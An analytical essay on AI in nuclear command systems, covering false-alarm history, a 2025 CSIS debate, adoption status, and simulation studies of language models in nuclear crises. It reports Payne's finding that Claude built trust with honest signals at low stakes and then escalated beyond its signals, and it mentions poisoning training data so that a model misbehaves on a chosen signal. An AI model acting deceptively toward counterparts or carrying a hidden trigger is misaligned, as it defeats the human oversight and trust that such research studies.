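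An alarm can be hard to dismiss even for someone who knows that most are false. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, got a call at four in the morning about the falling rocket body. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

A second, independent sensor can help more than a better version of the first. Suppose a radar wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the satellite's false alarms and correctly confirms 99% of the real attacks the satellite detects. In peacetime, with one false satellite alarm a year, an alarm from both would have about a 9% chance of being genuine, compared with 0.01% for an alarm from the satellite alone. This benefit disappears if both sensors feed one program and the fault is in that program.

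Better technology could also make people less careful. If a system gives one false alarm a year and officers act on one in 1,000 of them, they would make a disastrous mistake about once every 1,000 years. If a better system gives one false alarm a century, but officers act on one in five because it is so rarely wrong, they would make that mistake about once every 500 years. The better system would be twice as dangerous. These numbers are invented too, but the example shows that fewer false alarms reduce the risk only if people's trust doesn't grow faster than the system's accuracy.

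### What the old cases can show about AI

The history clearly supports one part of the sceptic's argument, that computers could mislead nuclear forces long before machine learning. It also shows that people could act on a warning without believing it. In June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers after any indication of an attack. Such a rule can have the same effect as automation bias, whatever the officer thinks of the machine.

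The absence of a war is weaker evidence, because it is compatible with both a low risk and a high one. Even if each of five serious alarms had a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war, there would still be a 59% chance that none did.

Those who think AI is different usually start with Horowitz's point about the lack of real attacks to train it on. A learning system could still use real data to recognise a launch. American satellites in 1980 already compared what they detected with recorded heat signatures of Soviet missiles, and governments have observed many test launches since. But the system would have to rely on simulations to judge whether a group of launches was an attack. A system trained on simulated attacks might be especially confident about one that got into the live data by mistake, as happened in the 1979 alarm.

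Another reply is that learned systems fail less predictably and are harder to inspect. The chip in 1980 produced numbers that looked wrong, and engineers could change the message format and add checks. A neural network might give a false but convincing account of an attack, and retraining it to remove one error could introduce others. But the old machines could also be hard to inspect. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in NORAD's system, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests.

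Supporters of AI can answer that people caused much of the trouble. GAO blamed the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 on faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages, and considered them all preventable. Better software might have stopped the false numbers before any bomber crew was alerted. Ford similarly argues that AI should be compared with the rushed decisions people would have to make now, not with perfect ones. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that false alarms are already much less likely than they were, though he also expects AI to bring some new kinds of failure.

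This is a good argument for better software, but it doesn't show that the software needs to learn. NORAD's remedies were an off-site test facility, a display of outgoing messages and some simple error checks, and none of them required AI. In 1985, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events were still occurring despite these remedies.

Both sides cite Petrov. Sceptics use his case to argue that the danger is old, because the computer that falsely reported an attack used no machine learning. Those worried about AI see in it the human judgment that AI could displace. Horowitz makes both points. He fears that a government might remove the watch officers if it trusted its algorithms completely, or that a future Petrov might defer to the machine.

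These inferences are compatible, since one is about the machine's error and the other is about the person who caught it. How AI would change the risk depends on whether the next officer has as much reason to doubt the machine as Petrov did. He had separate radar data, knew the software, and thought five missiles were too few for a real attack. Programmers could write that last judgment into the software as a rule, which would have rejected the 1983 alarm but would also reject a real attack with five missiles.

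## The 2025 CSIS debate on AI in nuclear command systems

On 24 January 2025, CSIS held a public debate on the motion that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in its NC3 systems. A central issue was whether an officer would still have Petrov's reasons to doubt a warning computer if it used modern AI. Sarah Mineiro, who runs the company Tanagra Enterprises and used to work at the Pentagon, argued for the motion. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, argued against it. He wrote *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons.

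Mineiro and Scharre disagreed less than their speeches made it seem. Mineiro described her own claim as "probably a little exaggerated for the purposes of debate". Scharre and Michael Depp had already written in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI, if governments used it properly, could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. Mineiro's and Scharre's answers under questioning are therefore a better guide to their actual disagreement than their opening statements.

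### Mineiro's case: AI is already there, and it saves time

Mineiro argued that AI suits every part of NC3 except a system that could release nuclear weapons with no person supervising it.

She first pointed out that AI already helps engineers design computer chips, processes images and signals, and analyses data from missile-warning sensors. A debater would call this argument "non-unique", but the safe use of a program that detects a rocket engine's heat is little evidence that a program advising a president on a rival's intentions would also be safe.

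Her main argument was that AI could give the president more time to decide. Software cannot lengthen a missile's flight of 25 to 30 minutes, but it can shorten the work that comes before the decision, such as identifying the missile and calculating its path. To use invented numbers, if this work took six minutes and AI cut it to two, the president would have four more minutes to think or to wait for data from another sensor.

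But software cannot make a missile rise into a radar's view any sooner, so people would still have to wait for a second kind of sensor. Hays warns that faster processing could lead people to bypass the sensors they need to confirm a first report. Scharre thought a president might spend the extra minutes wondering whether the algorithm was right, in which case AI would have added confusion to an already chaotic situation.

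Admiral Richard Correll, General Cotton's successor at US Strategic Command, warned in August 2026 that adversaries might use AI to speed up their targeting and so leave the United States less time to decide, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. American AI might then only restore the time that had been lost. That would still be a reason to adopt it, because without it the president would have even less time than today.

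Mineiro also argued that AI could improve planning, war games and exercises. This may be the safest part of her case, since planners work long before a crisis and have time to notice mistakes. As an example, she cited the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads and has invested heavily in supercomputers to model the effects of nuclear weapons. The example is less convincing because those simulations rest on known physics, and there is no comparable theory of how a frightened government will behave.

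### Scharre's case: brittleness and the Patriot shootings

Scharre argued that AI would fail when a government needed it most. A learning system tends to do well on cases that resemble its training data but can fail suddenly on others, a weakness called brittleness. Since there are no training data from a nuclear war, a warning system could perform well through years of peace, earn its operators' trust, and then fail in the first real crisis. Scharre compared this to self-driving cars that handled ordinary traffic well and then drove into parked cars or concrete barriers.

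He called brittleness "a unique feature of AI" because people can adapt to new conditions. That is a reasonable contrast between machines and people but a poor one between AI and older software, since ordinary programs also fail in conditions their programmers did not expect, as the Soviet satellite system did in 1983.

His main historical example has the same problem. In 2003, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre said the operators were nominally in control but did not understand the highly automated system, so in practice the machine was in charge. He told the story in a few sentences, without explaining what the operators saw, how long they had to decide, or how often the automation had been right. The example is good evidence that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee human judgment, but it doesn't show how often that safeguard fails.

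The Patriot shootings also don't show that AI creates the danger, because they came years before militaries began to adopt deep learning. Hays cites an even older case, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, in which he says automation left too little time to deliberate. A sceptic could use both cases to argue that people were losing control to machines long before modern AI. Scharre partly accepted this when he said that a very complicated rule-based system can also become too complex for its operators to understand.

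Scharre saw a clearer difference between AI and rule-based software in what happens after a failure. After the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, engineers could work out what had gone wrong in its rule-based software, but even the designers of a large neural network may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. If he is right, the new problem is that people may not be able to diagnose the machine's mistakes, and so may not know whether they have fixed them.

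He also warned about deliberate attacks. An adversary could feed a system inputs designed to fool it, or "poison" its training data so that it works normally until a chosen signal appears. This is worse than a random fault, such as the faulty chip that produced nonsense on a quiet night in June 1980, because an attacker would wait for a crisis and try to make the false picture convincing.

### Different meanings of AI

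Much of the disagreement came from the two speakers' different definitions of AI. Scharre was mostly talking about deep learning. Mineiro used the broader definition in American law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. It would include both a chatbot and the program that picked out missile plumes for American satellites in the 1970s. Mineiro acknowledged that people define AI in many other ways.

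The speakers agreed more when they discussed specific tasks. Scharre accepted AI for designing chips and flying aircraft on autopilot, because engineers can test both in peacetime and neither task changes in war. He had earlier cited a 2007 incident as evidence that the military makes mistakes with technology: the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone noticing. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned both speakers, replied that an automated reminder to check for nuclear weapons before take-off might have prevented the incident. Scharre agreed that such a check could help.

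Mineiro also made concessions. She said AI should not generate the plan for a nuclear response, and that its proper use was finding patterns in huge amounts of data. In her closing remarks, she said AI becomes less effective and less appropriate as the decision to strike gets closer, and that it belongs mainly in earlier work such as planning and identifying threats.

In his closing remarks, Scharre showed why "earlier" does not settle the matter. He was happy for AI to recognise mobile missile launchers in images, because there are plenty of images and each has a right answer. (Finding a rival's launchers can also make them easier to destroy, which is a separate danger.) But he called predicting a surprise attack "a terrible application" of AI, because there are no good data and the answer depends heavily on context.

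Prediction comes even earlier than detection, which gives people more time to check a machine's conclusion, but they may have less evidence to check it against. Radar can eventually confirm or refute a report that missiles are in flight, but it can't test the software's conclusion that a rival intends to launch tomorrow, because there are no missiles in the air yet.

### What "always/never" demands

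Both speakers accepted the always/never rule, but Scharre argued that AI cannot meet it. He said a program that reads X-rays slightly better than a radiologist may be good enough for medicine even if it is right only 80 or 90 percent of the time, but that this accuracy would not be good enough for nuclear command.

He was right that average accuracy is the wrong measure. A program that reported "no attack" every day would have had an almost perfect record throughout the missile age, but it would never warn of a real attack. If engineers make a warning program less sensitive to avoid false alarms, it becomes more likely to miss a real attack.

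But the always/never rule is about weapons and orders, and Scharre applied it to advice. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning, the order would still be valid and the launch would comply with the rule. The rule therefore offers little protection against the accident Scharre feared most. Preventing that accident requires a further standard for the information that reaches the president. That standard cannot be perfection, because existing sensors and human advisers would fail it too. A better standard is whether the whole system, including its people, would make fewer disastrous mistakes with AI than without it.

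Mineiro's position was also awkward, because she said that nuclear command was the one area where she would never accept risk, but also that some risk always remains. She answered that a person would still make the decision. Having a person decide helps only if they can recognise bad advice, which the Patriot operators apparently could not do.

Andrews asked Scharre what would change his mind. Scharre compared nuclear command with driving, where AI may already be better than people. He said human drivers are a low baseline, since about 30,000 people die on American roads each year. Companies can also test their cars on the roads where they will be used, and they have learned from accidents, whereas no accident is acceptable in nuclear command.

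A simple calculation shows how slowly a record without accidents builds confidence. If false alarms come at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none in *T* years is

e^(−rT).

If a system produces false alarms at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years falls to 5% when *r* × *T* is about 3. After ten years without a false alarm, testers could therefore be 95% confident only that the rate was below 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. They would need 300 years without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one a century.

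They could go faster by replaying recorded sensor data, but the recordings would contain only past conditions. Even a long, clean peacetime record would provide almost no evidence of how the program would interpret a real attack.

Explainable AI, meaning AI whose workings people can inspect and understand, might offer a way around the shortage of data. Answering an audience question, Scharre said it would be an "absolute gamechanger" but was still far off. If officers could see that an alarm came from a strange reflection, they could dismiss it without a record of a thousand earlier attacks. Scharre distinguished this from a chatbot that gives reasons for its answer. Those reasons may sound sensible but not be what produced the answer, as can also happen when people explain themselves.

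### Who is responsible for a bad input

An audience member also asked who would be accountable if AI failed. Mineiro answered that the person who makes the decision is responsible, and that in nuclear command everyone knows who has that authority. Heather Williams, the moderator, then asked whether it would always be possible to trace who was responsible if something went wrong and AI had contributed to the information the decision-maker received.

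"No. You would not," Mineiro said.

This was the most important concession of the debate. Mineiro said that nobody could always trace the source of the bad information behind a launch, not that nobody would be responsible for the launch. Older machines sometimes had this problem too. NORAD never fully explained how test data got into its live display in 1979. But AI could make tracing harder, because one company might train a model on data from several agencies, another might adapt it, and an officer might see only the final summary. Tracing also matters for safety, because after a false alarm someone has to find the fault before it happens again.

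Andrews asked Mineiro how rivals would react if the United States relied more on AI. She agreed that there was room for "real consternation" if each side had to guess how the other's leaders would decide with AI's help. That uncertainty could raise the risk even if the American system never made an error. She added that Russia and China were already investing heavily in AI, so American restraint would not necessarily stop the competition.

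She was less persuasive on China's apparent move toward launch on warning. Asked whether it raised the stakes of using AI, she said that the risk already existed and that the always/never requirement would not change. That does not mean AI would add little risk. If Chinese leaders had less time to check a warning, a given error in their software would be more likely to lead to a launch.

### What is known in late 2026

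Two months after the debate, General Cotton told Congress of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI and machine learning in nuclear systems. His wording seems to conflict with Mineiro's claim that AI was already in use throughout NC3. Both statements can be true if she was mainly describing older or narrower tools and he was describing newer ones.

Mishra and Reiner describe the AI in nuclear command systems as narrow, with each tool built for a specific job such as monitoring equipment, predicting part failures, or training operators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* adds that AI is used to maintain the warhead stockpile and in "some components" of NC3, a vague but typical phrase.

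According to Hays, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories among other objects, and the military is exploring AI that could tell real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. The Air Force is also building an AI-assisted battle management system, but for conventional operations. In January 2026, Hays found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the parts of NC3 where people make the critical decisions.

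That June, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some projects, including AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In 2024, Scharre and Depp had urged Washington to set clearer rules while adoption was still early. Two years later, the rest of the military had adopted AI quickly and used it for intelligence analysis and planning in operations against Iran, while nuclear command lagged behind.

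The exception for cybersecurity makes sense. Cortino and Murphy warn that an adversary could use AI to corrupt sensor data or interfere with orders, so the United States could not keep AI out of nuclear command just by declining to install it. A defensive program can also do damage by wrongly blocking a connection, but technicians can practise against simulated intruders far more often than against a nuclear attack.

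In the same month, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gave a more alarming account. It drew on government documents, contract records and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which take place before a missile leaves the ground and include predicting a launch and finding ways to prevent it. Mineiro had used the same phrase for the work she considered most suitable for AI. The article is a useful warning that early uses can be dangerous, especially if a prediction tempts a government to strike first. But a contract shows what an agency is buying, and a system can take years to work well enough for commanders to use.

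Strategic Command's statements fit the slower account better. In August 2026, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*, Correll listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks of a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation. But he also said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating new technologies generally, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He wanted AI to spot patterns that leaders might miss, and said it would not replace people in key decisions. As late as November, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) described existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and said that advances in AI "could" improve how they process and verify information.

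| Function | Publicly known status | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches with rule-based software | Deployed | Mishra and Reiner |
| Combining data from many sensors at NORAD | Deployed | Mishra and Reiner |
| Protecting NC3 from cyberattack | Being introduced | Scharre and Depp |
| Picking out missile trajectories with newer AI | Tested | Hays |
| Predicting a launch before it happens | Reported from contracts and statements, extent unclear | The New Republic |
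| Automating the launch decision | Rejected by officials | Hays |

The table leaves out one important route, which runs through systems outside NC3. The Arms Control Association points out that a great many of these systems feed information into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. As of March 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic said agencies used it there for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which relays these statements, notes that the Pentagon has not publicly described the full range of uses for such models. None of this is evidence that Claude was part of NC3.

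Suppose an analyst uses a language model to summarise reports about a rival's missile brigades, and the summary is included in the President's briefing during a crisis. AI would have influenced a nuclear decision even though no NC3 system contained it. If the summary left out an important doubt, investigators might never learn why. This scenario illustrates Mineiro's concession, and it could happen with tools the military already has.

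Secrecy makes it hard to know how far AI has entered nuclear command systems. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, compared AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States, and had to rely on technical, media and industry reports because official statements were too unclear. A lack of public evidence for a particular use of AI is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses it that way. It is stronger evidence against claims that AI has already transformed nuclear command, since people who make them can seldom point to a specific system.

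The Pentagon will have many chances to add AI to NC3. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate that it will spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising these systems from 2025 through 2034. The next dispute may be about advice rather than launch authority. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, but opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions. The same software could be useful for planning but dangerous in a command post during a crisis. Hays sees value in similar tools, but puts AI advice in a fast-moving crisis in his highest risk category if leaders treat it as authoritative.

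### How the claims about AI's limits have aged

Some of what Scharre said in January 2025 is now out of date. He described AI as "terrible at adapting to novelty" and effectively blind outside its training data. By late 2026, the strongest systems were solving research problems whose answers had not been in any training data. They still make strange mistakes, but the claim that AI cannot handle anything new is no longer a good reason to reject its use in nuclear command.

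His point about context has weakened too. He said an AI in Petrov's place would not have known enough to wonder why the United States had launched only five missiles. A current language model has almost certainly been trained on accounts of the Petrov incident and could raise the same doubt in seconds. That doesn't prove it would weigh the doubt sensibly in a different crisis, with different weapons and a deadline.

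AI progress on hard problems in mathematics or programming does not carry over directly to missile warning. In those fields, an AI can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes a reliable check. A warning officer has no such check while the missile is in flight and has to act on the first answer or ignore it. A system that performs brilliantly on average could therefore still be unsuitable for missile warning.

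More capable AI may be harder for humans to oversee. Hays thinks that an AI's conclusions become more difficult to explain as the systems grow more capable, so the condition that Scharre said would change his mind is not clearly closer to being met. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* studied non-nuclear command and found that over-reliance on automated tools may erode professional judgment. It recommends that staff keep the skills to challenge a machine's output. That will be hard if the output is nearly always right and draws on more information than they have.

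Scharre's claim that AI is "a long, long way" from the assurance that nuclear command needs has held up best, because evidence of that assurance takes time to collect. If the Pentagon had installed a flawless warning program the day after the debate, the program would have run for less than two years by December 2026. From that record, by the earlier calculation, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the program raised fewer than about 1.6 false alarms a year.

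More capable AI could speed up some of this work by inventing unusual scenarios and searching for inputs that fool a warning system. Engineers could then fix many flaws before anyone relied on the system. They would still have to decide whether the invented crises were enough like a real one, and more computing can't settle that without a real crisis for comparison.

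## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers record the choices language models make in simulated crises because outsiders cannot watch a model advise a government during a real nuclear crisis. This work began in 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run imaginary nations, and Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

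Two larger studies from 2026 now dominate the argument, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, 95% of games reached a level labelled nuclear use, while in the other, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

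The two countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and a cautious, Harvard-educated president. Beta has 347 warheads, a much larger army and an unpredictable premier. The seven scenarios include a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and a crisis in which each side fears a first strike. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

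On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. It picked from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's 1965 ladder. The options' scores ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions. The models received descriptions of the options but not the scores. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side with the more forceful action generally gained territory. A lead of five points won the game.

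Payne counted a signal as matching an action if their scores were within 50 points of each other. GPT-5.2's signals matched its actions 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's pattern changed as the crisis grew. Its actions below 200 points matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 points went further than it had signalled. Payne sees this as a cunning strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later.

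The scoring may exaggerate that contrast. Large military exercises score 40 and a full-scale assault scores 80, so a model could announce exercises, launch an assault and still count as honest. The nuclear options are scored further apart, so going one step beyond a signal usually counts as a mismatch. According to the paper's step-by-step account, each side saw the other's signal only after both had moved, so a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not disguise the move it came with.

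Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini four. GPT-5.2 changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Of its 12 games, it lost all four without a deadline, usually while showing restraint, but won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games by chance only about 3% of the time.

But the deadline scenarios also had more frightening instructions. The first-strike scenario told both sides that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation", and another said that all options had to be considered when the alternative was the nation's destruction. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the text.

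No model chose any of the eight options below zero, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The most conciliatory action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of their decisions.

### What the 95% figure counts

Payne uses the 95% figure for two different results. In 95% of games, or 20 of 21, both sides at least signalled that they were considering nuclear weapons. In 95% of games, at least one side took an action that scored 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Journalists who cite the figure usually mean the second result. Neither result measures all-out nuclear war, which happened in three games.

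| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | Games in which either side reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| "Strategic threat" (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% | 14% |

"Tactical use" is a loose label because two of the options above 450 are threats. At 850 a state targets the enemy's major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it gives a final warning. A model that went straight to either option would be counted as having used a nuclear weapon even though it had not fired one.

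Some of the recorded actions were also accidents. Once a model chose any nuclear option, even a signal, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing its choice with an option one to three steps higher. The 95% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon.

Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the software moved this up three steps to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario, although some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose it too.

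### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested models in a way closer to asking an adviser for an opinion. Each question describes a situation and asks what a particular country should do, with no opponent, no second turn and no way to win.

The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about how far to escalate a crisis, 25 about whether to cooperate on arms control, 25 about how strongly to intervene against another country's nuclear programme, and 25 about whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, which produced 380,560 responses.

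Each escalation question has five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. There is no correct answer, so the benchmark measures how often a model picks each option, weighting every scenario equally. Its main measure is the share of answers that choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

That share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often (1.9% of its answers), but it also recommended no escalation most often (58%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use.

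A model's answers about crises poorly predicted its answers on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but declined arms control more often than five of the other seven models. All the models nearly always advised against building nuclear weapons.

Averaged across models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% when the model advised North Korea, 20% when it advised Pakistan and about 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies and some threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

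To test the effect of wording, the team added two sentences to the escalation questions. One said the country's survival was at stake, and the other raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant increase for the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share changed significantly. The team always added the sentences as a pair, so their separate effects are unknown.

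Models also changed their answers when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model might therefore advise one officer to make a nuclear threat and another, who asked the same question, to do nothing.

### Why 95% and 2% can both be right

The two studies measure different things. Payne's figure is a share of whole games, and a game averaged almost 16 turns with two players, or about 31 choices. Jensen and colleagues report a share of single answers. Suppose every choice in a game had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use. The chance of at least one in the game would be

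1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%.

If choices were independent, a 9% chance of nuclear use per choice would lead to nuclear use in 95% of games. In practice, each side reacts to the other, but the calculation shows how a fairly rare choice can appear in nearly every game.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the task. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached 450 or more in 64% of its games, where it had an opponent and a contest to win, but it recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on the benchmark, as did every other model.

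### How the result spread

The university's announcement already mixed up the two meanings of 95%. The headline of *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) applies the figure to nuclear threats, but further down Payne applies it to the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

News reports mostly left out the threats. Common Dreams wrote that the models "decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios", which ignores the accidents and confuses 21 games with seven scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly reported the figure as 20 of 21 matches, but its headline also said the models had launched three strategic strikes, when two were accidents. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* described nuclear escalation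 as "unavoidable" in nearly every scenario. But the models had other options on every turn, and when GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presented the result as a warning about the present. It noted that militaries already use AI to support decisions and that American forces had used Claude in the January raid on Nicolás Maduro. It said the research suggested that such systems may escalate quickly under pressure. The raid is evidence that armed forces use these models, and the games indicate how the models behave when playing rival leaders, but neither shows what a model advised in a real operation or whether anyone followed the advice.

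Axios also reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear use, but that figure covers every nuclear-level action, including signals. Payne (2026) had made the same mistake when summarizing the study in *Shall we play a game?*. For actions that scored 450 or more, the study gives a rate of 18% in one place and 14% in another.

A New York Post headline said that AI was more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) called this accurate. But Payne's game had no human players to compare the models with. The article also said that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but the 95% was a share of games, not of decisions. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, no model's actions reached the tactical level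 more than 11% of the time. The post adds that a member of Congress's Committee on Foreign Affairs shared the coverage while discussing related legislation.

Nazir and Imtiaz made the strongest claim in their policy piece *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, writing that the simulation had "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. Payne found little sign of that norm at the tactical level, but the models rarely chose all-out war, and three models in one game cannot prove anything about AI systems in general. Jensen and colleagues describe their own results as consistent with the taboo, but they worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could make them seem normal.

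### Objections to the simulations

*AI goes nuclear* (2026) reports that Edward Geist of RAND thinks Payne's simulator seems to give players strong incentives to escalate. The rules support him, since more forceful actions generally gained territory and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A side that chose all-out war alone could win. Conceding usually lost territory, so the models' refusal to concede may reflect the game as much as the models. The simulator's accidents could only make an action more forceful.

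Another experiment, described in War on the Rocks, suggests how much the setup matters. In it, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a border dispute, and the players set their own goals. The players avoided war in the first two rounds, even after the testers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons.

But the rules cannot explain why different models behaved differently in the same scenario. In the alliance scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities, while GPT-5.2, playing against itself, never went beyond signalling. Each pairing played only one game, so this is weak evidence that the choice of model matters.

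Critics also object that a model loses nothing in a simulated war, and that names like "State Alpha" make it obvious the crisis is invented. Human wargames have the same problem, and strategists still learn from them. But human players bring professional habits and a fear of nuclear war that they would also have in a real crisis. Nobody can tell from these games whether a model would be more or less careful if its instructions and data came from a real command post.

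AI Frontiers makes a different objection, that no government has given a model the role it plays in these studies. Payne's argument does not depend on whether leaders would ever delegate a launch, which is a separate dispute. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios, but people already use models for advice. That is a good reason to study the subject, but it also exposes a weakness in his study. Payne tested models as leaders trying to win, while an adviser would have a different job and could present several options. The benchmark comes closer because models must recommend an action, but its fixed options leave out much of what a good adviser might suggest, such as private talks or waiting for more information. When the team let models reject the listed options in a small sample, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating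 with conditions.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, find the escalation unsurprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would. A model trained on this material gets a distorted picture. If this explanation is right, it is a reason to worry more about using models as advisers, since a model that advises a general has been trained on the same books.

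The best reason to run these tests is that they can reveal a problem before anyone relies on a model. For example, a buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines might have concluded that it was safely restrained. The benchmark also gives buyers a reason to ask each question many times. Both studies' results apply only to the versions tested, so a military would have to repeat the tests on the model it planned to use, with the instructions and documents its staff would give it.

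### Using simulations to study human strategy

Payne hopes that models can also help researchers understand human crises, because they can play thousands of games that would be too expensive to run with people. He adds that researchers would need to know where the models reason like humans and where they do not.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. He gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, made it weigh escalation against restraint, and ran it hundreds of times. Nuclear first use usually occurred when a country was about to lose a regional war but its survival was not yet at risk. The strikes were usually limited, and few wars ended in a clear victory.

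Keay says that exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold for first use. That is encouraging, but he had built insights from human exercises into the simulations, so the agreement may partly reflect those insights. A more convincing test would have the model predict the results of exercises it had never seen.

Panda and Reddie are more sceptical. They think it is a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgment. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, suggest how an enemy might respond and find patterns in the notes from human games. Their objection is strongest against using simulations to predict what leaders would do, and weaker when a simulation only suggests a path to war that planners had overlooked, since people can then judge for themselves whether the path is plausible.

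### What would test the effect on people

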